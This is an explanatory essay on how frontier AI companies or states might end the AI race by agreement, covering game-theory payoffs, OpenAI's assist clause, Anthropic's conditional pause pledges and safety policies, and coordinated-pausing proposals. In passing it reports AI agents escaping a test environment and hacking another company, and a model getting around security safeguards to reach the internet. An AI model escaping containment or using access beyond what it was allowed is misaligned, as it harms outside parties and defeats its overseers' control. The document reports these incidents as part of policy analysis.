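# Ending the AI race by agreement: a few states or many companies

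## The race and who would have to agree to end it

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence first, in which each party fears falling behind if it is more cautious. The parties are frontier companies (called labs in the field), which build AI at or near the highest level of capability, and the governments of the countries where those companies work. A company that spends six more months testing a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that skipped the tests, and a government that orders its companies to slow down may see another country's companies overtake them.

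Many people in the AI race think the technology they are building is dangerous. They worry about losing control of AI systems and about attackers using them for hacking or to make biological weapons. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone.

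Proposals to end the AI race by agreement differ over who should sign. Some people want the companies to agree among themselves, and others want a treaty between a few states. Under a mixed approach, each government would bind its own companies before making any agreement with other governments.

### What an exit could mean

The mildest way out of the race is to slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs the US company Anthropic, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He used "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work.

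A temporary pause stops some kinds of work for a set time, or until the parties meet a condition. The best-known request for one, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked for at least six months. Amodei thought this made little sense at the time, because researchers could not learn much about the risks from such weak models. He now thinks researchers could use an extra year or two well. Individual companies do sometimes pause part of their work, but that doesn't stop the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI halted parts of its frontier work in 2026 after its own AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

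The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, comes close to a long halt, meaning one that lasts for years. In it, humanity delays superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040, while ordinary AI keeps improving. Introducing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the same world if the US and Chinese governments did not act decisively. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway AI self-improvement and use the extra decade for safety research. A stricter halt would forbid all training of more capable models until someone could make a credible case that the next one was safe.

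Finally, the parties could pursue a joint project, in which they build together or one stops and helps the other finish. This would leave no rival to restrain, but the parties would have to decide who controls the result, a question that a speed limit mostly avoids.

What the parties have to promise depends on how they choose to end the race. The more complete the halt in AI development, the more a party could gain by cheating, because its rivals are not advancing. A limit on the pace of development makes cheating less tempting, but someone has to measure that pace.

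### Two games with one number changed

Game theorists describe such situations with payoff tables. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race on, and that higher numbers mean better results for the party concerned. In a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races on |
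|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races on** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races either way, B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Trust does not help, because even if A is certain that B will keep a promise to slow down, A still does better by breaking its own.

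Someone outside the game has to change the payoffs. Suppose a court imposes a fine of 2 on whoever races. If its rival slows, A now gets 2 for racing instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 it gets for slowing. If its rival races, A gets −1 for racing, which is worse than the 0 it gets for slowing. Any fine above 1 makes slowing the better choice, provided the court always catches the racer. If the court catches only half of racers, the fine has to exceed 2.

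Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep an agreement without a court to enforce it, because each can punish the others' cheating later. This works poorly if a single round might decide the race for good, which people who fear recursive self-improvement think is possible.

In an assurance game each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the others will. Only the reward for racing alone differs from the table above, at 2 instead of 4:

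| Assurance game | B slows down | B races on |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races on** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A party has payoffs like these if it believes there is little to gain from being first to build something nobody can control. It wants to slow down if the other slows down and to race if the other races, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A believes B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing brings A 3*p* on average and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Good evidence that B will slow down is enough to make slowing A's better choice, without fines for racing.

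How high *p*, the probability that the other side also slows, must be depends on what A loses by slowing alone. If that outcome is worth −7 to A instead of 0, *p* has to exceed eight ninths, or nearly 90%. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, seems to have a loss of that size in mind. "We can't pause," Bessent said in remarks that Axios quoted, "because the Chinese won't pause", and if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". With a loss that large, even a party that would much prefer a joint slowdown will race if it has a modest suspicion that the other side won't slow.

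Axios called the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer slowing together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both points hold in both tables. The tables differ in what a party would do if it *knew* that the others had stopped. The public statements of 2026 are little help in choosing between them, since almost all concern the danger of stopping alone. The parties' payoffs may also differ. If A has assurance payoffs and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will race, and A will race too because it can work out what B will do.

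### Who is racing in late 2026

The United States has only a few frontier AI companies, though the exact count depends on where one draws the line. In a commentary of 28 November, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, spoke in March of "at least five frontier AI labs" in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

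Chinese companies are harder to count. Early in 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a strong, cheap model, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five US companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. By late 2026, Gul could name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and several more, and put the total in the dozens. One of them is Meituan, a food-delivery company, which in June released a model that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

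Few of the dozens of companies with models are near the frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score, and in its data to December 2025, models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all scored about 145, while the best from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 150 and 154. Spending differs too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) combined. An agreement might therefore have to include three to five American companies and perhaps a handful of Chinese ones, though many others could catch up.

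Nearly all of these companies are under the jurisdiction of one of two governments. The French company Mistral is an exception, but its models score well below the leaders in Epoch AI's data. Google's AI arm, Google DeepMind, is a partial exception because it is British as well as American.

Estimates of how far China trails the United States depend on what is measured. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. Then in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the top American models at one kind of programming, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the gap closed. But Kimi K3 still trailed when the British and American government institutes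 tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By late November, as the United States tightened its controls on chips, the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag at up to nine months.

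Other figures make the race look like a tie, but small percentages can hide a lot of progress. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding of a 2.7% gap in March, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from the Chinese state press, gives about 3%. In 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone may download and run) trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on Epoch AI's scale, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. That gap is around 5%, but it equals four months of progress, or the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. For general capability, an estimate of seven to nine months looks better supported.

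Anyone planning a slowdown may instead need to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. Some of China's capability is homegrown, but some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and "distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs. Chinese companies that rely on distillation would have less to copy if American models stopped improving, so China might slow down somewhat too.

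### From rival labs to rival nations

When OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, it saw its rivals as other projects trying to build the same thing. By 2025 the rival was usually a country. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (quoted in ChinaTalk) that DeepSeek's releases made export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China, "even more existentially important". In its response to the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the subjects that deserved more attention. By March 2026, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission of the US Congress, described two countries "locked in a contest" that would shape the balance of power for decades.

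Role-playing games show a similar drift within an afternoon. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions in which teams played governments and AI companies. The companies began by racing one another, then US firms typically joined with Washington and Chinese firms with Beijing. Cooperation was rare unless a government imposed it, and deception was common even after the players had agreed to slow down. The findings are based on three facilitators' memories of the games, and the players already knew the story of US–Chinese rivalry, so the findings are better evidence of how people picture the race than of how a real one would go.

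How people picture the race affects which remedies they consider. Those who see rival companies think of pledges, industry standards and domestic law, while those who see rival nations think of treaties and export controls, or simply of winning. The two groups can also judge the same measure in opposite ways. Bessent would see a US law that slowed every American company equally as surrender, even though it would end the race among those companies.

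Each picture is also incomplete. A pact among American companies would not restrain Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. The national picture treats China as one player, but by Gul's account its companies compete with each other as hard as they do with foreign rivals, so Beijing would still have to restrain many developers after signing an agreement. The two states also may not have the same goal. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. If so, Beijing might lose little by giving up frontier development, though Hajdari saw no sign in July that it wanted to slow down.

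### What any agreement needs, and where the positions divide

Three terms recur in every proposal. Verification is how parties to an agreement confirm that the others are keeping it, for example through inspectors based inside each company. In the assurance game, it raises *p*. Breakout means secretly or suddenly resuming forbidden work to gain a lead before the others can respond. Its danger depends on timing. A party that needs two years to get ahead poses little threat if the others would notice within a month. Enforcement means making a party comply, or punishing it for a breach, through courts, fines, sanctions or force. The AI Futures Project goes as far as "mutually assured compute destruction", a standoff in which each side could destroy the other's computing hardware.

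The people who favour an agreement among companies and those who favour one among states part over three questions.

1. Do fewer parties agree more easily? Two governments could cover nearly the whole frontier, where a pact among companies might need ten or more signatures. But each government would have to bring its own companies along.

2. Can each party tell whether the others have stopped? A promise to slow down is worth little in either game if nobody can check it, and rival companies and rival states do not have the same means of looking inside one another's projects.

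3. Does a state's power to enforce make up for its distrust of other states? A government can fine a company or shut it down, which no company can do to a competitor. No court stands over Washington and Beijing in the same way, and when their leaders met in September 2026 they agreed, on AI, only to set up a channel for handling incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, as Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported.

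## What a single company can promise: assist clauses and conditional pauses

A company that wants the race to end can make a promise on its own about what it will do if a rival gets close to the goal first, or if the others stop. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit.

### The assist clause

OpenAI put the promise in its Charter, a short statement of principles. It wrote that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this.

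OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. In its assist clause, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

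Suppose a company is three months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else. Without the clause, it can spend at most three months on extra safety work before OpenAI overtakes it. If OpenAI stops and helps, it has about a year. This requires no treaty or new law. The leader does not have to promise anything in return, and it does not need inspectors to check that OpenAI has stopped, provided that OpenAI's researchers and chips are now working on the leader's project. The clause also gives rivals a reason to be careful, because OpenAI would not help a reckless project.

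All of this depends on the leader believing the promise while it is still deciding how fast to go, and OpenAI gave it little basis for doing so. Nobody outside OpenAI is responsible for deciding whether a rival is value-aligned, so OpenAI would have to judge its competitor itself, just when a favourable verdict would hurt OpenAI most. Even honest judges could disagree. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model so that it could work on safety and security. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, in the same month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

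OpenAI gave the trigger only as an example of what a condition "might be". It did not say whose estimate of the odds would count, or what would happen if it gave a rival a 55% chance of success within two years and itself a 60% chance. "Assisting" is also vague. It could mean handing over chips, staff and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or only lending a few safety researchers. Any deal would need the rival's consent, and competition law may limit what two leading companies can arrange.

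OpenAI had no shareholders to object to the assist clause in 2018, but it launched a commercial subsidiary the following year to raise money. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to keep OpenAI's incentives in line with a good outcome. The cap matters to the clause because investors with limited returns have less to lose if the company gives up the race. But the Charter doesn't cover what OpenAI would owe those investors if it did give up, and it gives nobody the right to sue OpenAI for staying in the race.

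### Whether a rival has already met the condition

A blog post from early 2026 argued that, under its own Charter, OpenAI should already have stopped competing and started helping a rival. As summarised in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the post pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was by then predicting AGI in roughly two years, and that public rankings put OpenAI's main models behind those of Anthropic and Google.

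The post's argument doesn't quite work. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is not an estimate of one particular rival's chance of building it. The rankings compare models already released, and the three leaders' scores were close. The argument also assumes that Anthropic or Google counts as value-aligned. Still, OpenAI had published no test that could show the condition was not met, so it could not have refuted the post by citing its own rules.

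By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's assist clause applies only if a rival gets close to AGI first, so it requires nothing of OpenAI if OpenAI is in front. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If he is right, it is hard to see which project would deserve OpenAI's help.

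### What is left of the clause

The clause nearly disappeared in 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. One was that the new company adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose signatories included a former OpenAI employee.

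The campaigners welcomed the concession but pointed out that the promise to stop and assist is not in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. They also asked OpenAI to publish any information about how it would carry out the promise.

Other parts of the restructuring made the promise harder to keep. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI, which they previously excluded. Shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the nonprofit's 26% stake is too small to block such a vote by itself. However, directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A decision to stop competing might count as one of those questions, in which case they would have to ignore the shareholders'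 losses, but nobody has tested this.

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), with no assist clause. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This forecasts cooperation but sets no trigger for it, and it doesn't involve giving way to anyone. Euronews treated the omission as a change of policy, reporting in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

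That goes a little too far. Altman's text neither mentions the Charter nor repeals it, and OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June. The company also remains bound by its agreement with the two attorneys general, who can check its compliance. So the 2018 text still has some standing as a statement of principles that OpenAI has agreed to follow. It is much weaker as a duty to stop, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival had met the condition. A competitor planning its safety work in late 2026 would be unwise to count on OpenAI stopping.

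### An offer to pause if the others do

A company gives up less with a conditional pause pledge than with an assist clause. It slows down only if its rivals do the same, so it can keep its place in the race, whereas an assist clause commits it to giving up the race to a rival.

The clearest example is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The paper is about recursive self-improvement, and part of its evidence is that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They wrote that if there were a way to check that developers around the world had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily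 pause", provided the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

"We expect that we would" is weaker than "we commit" in OpenAI's Charter. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Favaro and Clark admitted that hidden training runs are hard to detect and that a lab that cheated could take the lead. The Institute promised to do research towards the missing systems and to bring policymakers and other companies together to discuss them.

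Favaro and Clark accepted that one lab could pause immediately, but said this "accomplishes much less". A pause by one lab would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. If the lead passed to the least cautious developer, everyone could end up less safe. OpenAI argued instead, in a report published the day before, that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

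If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional pledge is worth little, because the company that makes it gains by breaking it. In an assurance game the pledge is believable, and announcing it makes the other companies more confident. But if A will slow down only after B has, and B has said the same about A, both keep racing until somebody arranges for them to stop together.

Critics suspect that a company can safely make such an offer because nobody will ever accept it. gentic.news, an AI news site, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI's talk of a worldwide slowdown set a bar "nearly impossible to reach". Talks at the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had produced principles but no way to enforce them, and China, the United States and the European Union disagreed about how far and how fast to regulate.

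Conditional pledges worry people because they can earn a company goodwill at little expected cost. Suppose a joint pause would cost a company $10 billion, and there is a 2% chance that its conditions are ever met. The pledge then costs $200 million on average, while the company gets the goodwill immediately. The expected cost is even lower for a company that intends to break its word. The worry became harder to dismiss when Amodei called a pause infeasible five months after his company offered to join a verified one.

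A company that sincerely wanted a pause would attach much the same condition, because it too would fear handing the lead to someone more reckless. Although the condition is worldwide, it covers only developers at or near the frontier, which might mean about ten companies. The pledge also offers slowing down as well as pausing, and Amodei supports slowing down.

The wording of the offer can't settle whether it is sincere, but the company's conduct can help. A company that means it should be trying to make the condition easier to meet, even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic has done some of this. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company, whatever its rivals did, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He called this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. By November, he wrote, the evaluators had begun work. Alex Bores, a New York state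 legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. His example, which Axios reported, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

Companies have also slowed down alone, though not by much. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic then put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until January 2027 at the earliest. According to Nolan, the delay would last at least six weeks, and Anthropic could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress. The company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

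Both companies acknowledged that slowing down weakens a company's competitive position. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But a six-week delay is little evidence of how much a year's pause would hurt.

These steps show how cautiously a company commits itself when it acts alone. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic's own trial of such a wait lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he suggested for all companies.

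### Promises that follow a rival

Companies also make promises about their rivals in their safety policies, which set out the protections they will have in place before they train or release a dangerous model. These promises affect ordinary decisions, so they may matter sooner than a promise about the last stage of the race.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

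Then Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". One view in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was that the old policy had been unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold companies to account for broken promises. Nobody outside the company could have stopped the change. Anthropic's board approves revisions after consulting a trust that the company set up to represent the long-term public interest. The company issued nine versions in under three years.

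The ninth, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds some promises that depend on competitors. The main promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

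| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
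| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak protections | Nothing definite, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the race that most people worry about, and in that case Anthropic remains free to continue. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

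OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced that version in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

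Following rivals can raise standards. Anthropic has promised to try to match any better protection that another company finds, if it costs little. Amodei calls the wider effect a "race to the top". For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but doubted the bargain as a whole. A company influences its rivals most when it leads, but staying in the lead makes everyone go faster. If Anthropic's best practice is still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, its rivals are speeding up in exchange for a standard that won't protect anyone.

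The same habit can also lower standards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. Company A scores 8 and company B scores 7, and each allows itself to drop to one point above its least careful rival. Company C then releases a powerful model with safeguards that score 3. A and B may both drop to 4, although neither has any new evidence that its own models are safe.

OpenAI's test of overall risk should make such a slide harder but may not prevent it. If criminals can already get dangerous help from C's model, weaker safeguards at A add only a little to the danger, and weaker safeguards at B add even less. Each company can pass the test because it measures its added risk against a level that the previous company has already raised.

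These promises are also much easier to loosen than to tighten. A single careless release lets OpenAI consider lowering its requirements. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections applies only if every competitor at the frontier is careful, so one reckless company is enough to suspend it. The 2023 policy avoided this weakness by requiring Anthropic to meet its standard whatever anyone else did. Anthropic gave up that requirement before a rival had forced it to. In explaining the change, it described a situation in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, and added that this "has not yet arisen".

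## The case for an agreement among the companies

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause because its rivals had made no such promise. If they had all made it together, none of them would have had to pause alone. Supporters of an agreement among the companies think the few firms at the frontier could write one themselves, and sooner than any government could.

### Why companies might manage it

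Some of the firmest support comes from politicians who regulate the industry. On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The labs would negotiate the terms jointly, and third parties would verify them. The sponsors argued that the labs have the technical expertise and that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. They still wanted laws and international action, but thought coordinated efforts to slow frontier development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. Bores has also accused technology companies of lobbying against what they support in public, so the group knew that the firms might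 not act on their stated positions.

Speed matters because AI is improving quickly. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a law takes two years to pass and come into force, the length would double six times, and AI could handle tasks about 64 times as long as when work on the bill began. If companies reached an agreement in four months, the length would double only once.

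A pause needs precise terms. Someone has to say which experiments count as frontier work, which test results should stop that work, and where a cheater would hide a training run. The people who know most about these questions work at the labs. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) offers this as proof that rivals can work together on safety. But the tests focused on models already on sale, and a pause would depend on access to unreleased ones.

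Many of the people who would negotiate also know one another and share worries. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories of July's Pacing the Frontier petition included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who also signed, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate", according to Axios. Researchers also move between the companies, and this shared professional community makes it easier to agree on what is dangerous. Employees who believe in a pause might report an employer that broke it.

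Finally, each company can suffer from a rival's accident. In the summer, OpenAI halted some of its work after its own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The political anger that followed was directed at other AI companies too. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, whoever made it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Even a company that didn't value safety for its own sake would therefore have a reason to care how carefully its competitors work.

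### The conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out a theory of when such companies cooperate. They argued that customers, courts and regulators give a company reasons to make its products safe, but that competition to be first can lead it to spend less on safety than it otherwise would. They called this a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is an example.

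Researchers have identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each one changes a number in a game where two developers, A and B, choose whether to slow down or race on. In the assurance version of the game, A gets 3 if both slow down, 0 if only A slows down, 2 if only A races, and 1 if both race.

| Condition | What it means for A | What changes in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A is confident that B will cooperate | *p*, the probability that B slows down, goes up |
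| Shared upside | A gains a lot if both cooperate | The 3 goes up |
| Low exposure | A loses little if it cooperates and B does not | The 0 goes up |
| Low advantage | A gains little by exploiting B's restraint | The 2 goes down |
| Shared downside | A does badly if neither cooperates | The 1 goes down |

Small changes in the payoffs can together greatly reduce how confident A must be that B will slow down. With the original numbers, A will slow down only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose that fear of an accident lowers the payoff when both race from 1 to 0.5, and that loyal customers raise the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 0.25. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing brings A 3*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, and racing brings 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). Slowing is then better for A whenever *p* is above 20%.

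Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would first need something to cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to below 3, such as fear of losing control of the winning system. They would then be in an assurance game, and trust would start to matter.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield proposed several ways to make cooperation among companies more likely. Companies could correct false beliefs about one another's intentions, work together on research problems they share, open more of their development to outside oversight, and reward high safety standards. These steps are all much milder than a pause. Their theory explains what would make companies willing to sign an agreement, but the companies would still need an agreement specifying who stops and when.

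### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, because it turns out to have such a capability, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
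3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put protections in place.
5. They resume work once they have met defined safety thresholds.

The main advantage comes from the third step. Suppose company A finds that its newest model can design a dangerous virus, and needs three months to fix the problem. If A stops alone, it falls three months behind B and C, so it has a strong reason to avoid looking for such problems or to interpret the results generously. If B and C stop for the same three months, A does not fall behind by testing honestly. B and C also learn of a danger their own next models may share.

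Because a failed test triggers the pause, the companies don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. An optimist who thinks no model will fail should expect to lose little by signing. But a test that misses a dangerous capability will not trigger the pause.

The plan could go wrong in other ways. B can argue that its model isn't "similar" to A's. A has to reveal enough for B to recognise the danger, but too much detail could help someone reproduce it. A company far behind might welcome a failed test because it would stop the leader. Since every failure costs the whole group money, companies might press one another to make the tests easier.

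Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the plan, which differ in how firmly a company has committed itself before a test fails. Felstead explains that the legal risk in the United States also differs among the versions.

| Version | What makes a company stop | Legal risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because each company acts alone |
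| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, because competitors have agreed to limit supply |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests several developers' models | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A law that requires tests and pauses | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A company that pauses only voluntarily can change its mind on the day its model fails a test, when stopping is most expensive. A pausing agreement makes it accountable to the other companies, which could penalize it for breaking the agreement. A shared auditor takes the decision away from the company whose model failed and applies the same tests to every company. But the companies still choose and pay the auditor, and could presumably end their contracts with it. Only a legal requirement binds a company that never wanted to join,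 and a government would have to enforce it.

### What the companies had already signed

Before September 2026 the leading companies had two well-known arrangements for cooperating on safety, and neither of them went beyond the voluntary version.

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit run by the companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) nor any Chinese company was among them. The members support a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 they announced a voluntary arrangement for sharing information with each other, but they have published very little about how it works. If it works well, it could carry the warnings in the third step of coordinated pausing, though members have not promised to stop when they receive one.

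The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further on paper. Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), accepted them at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety policy defining which risks it would find intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level.

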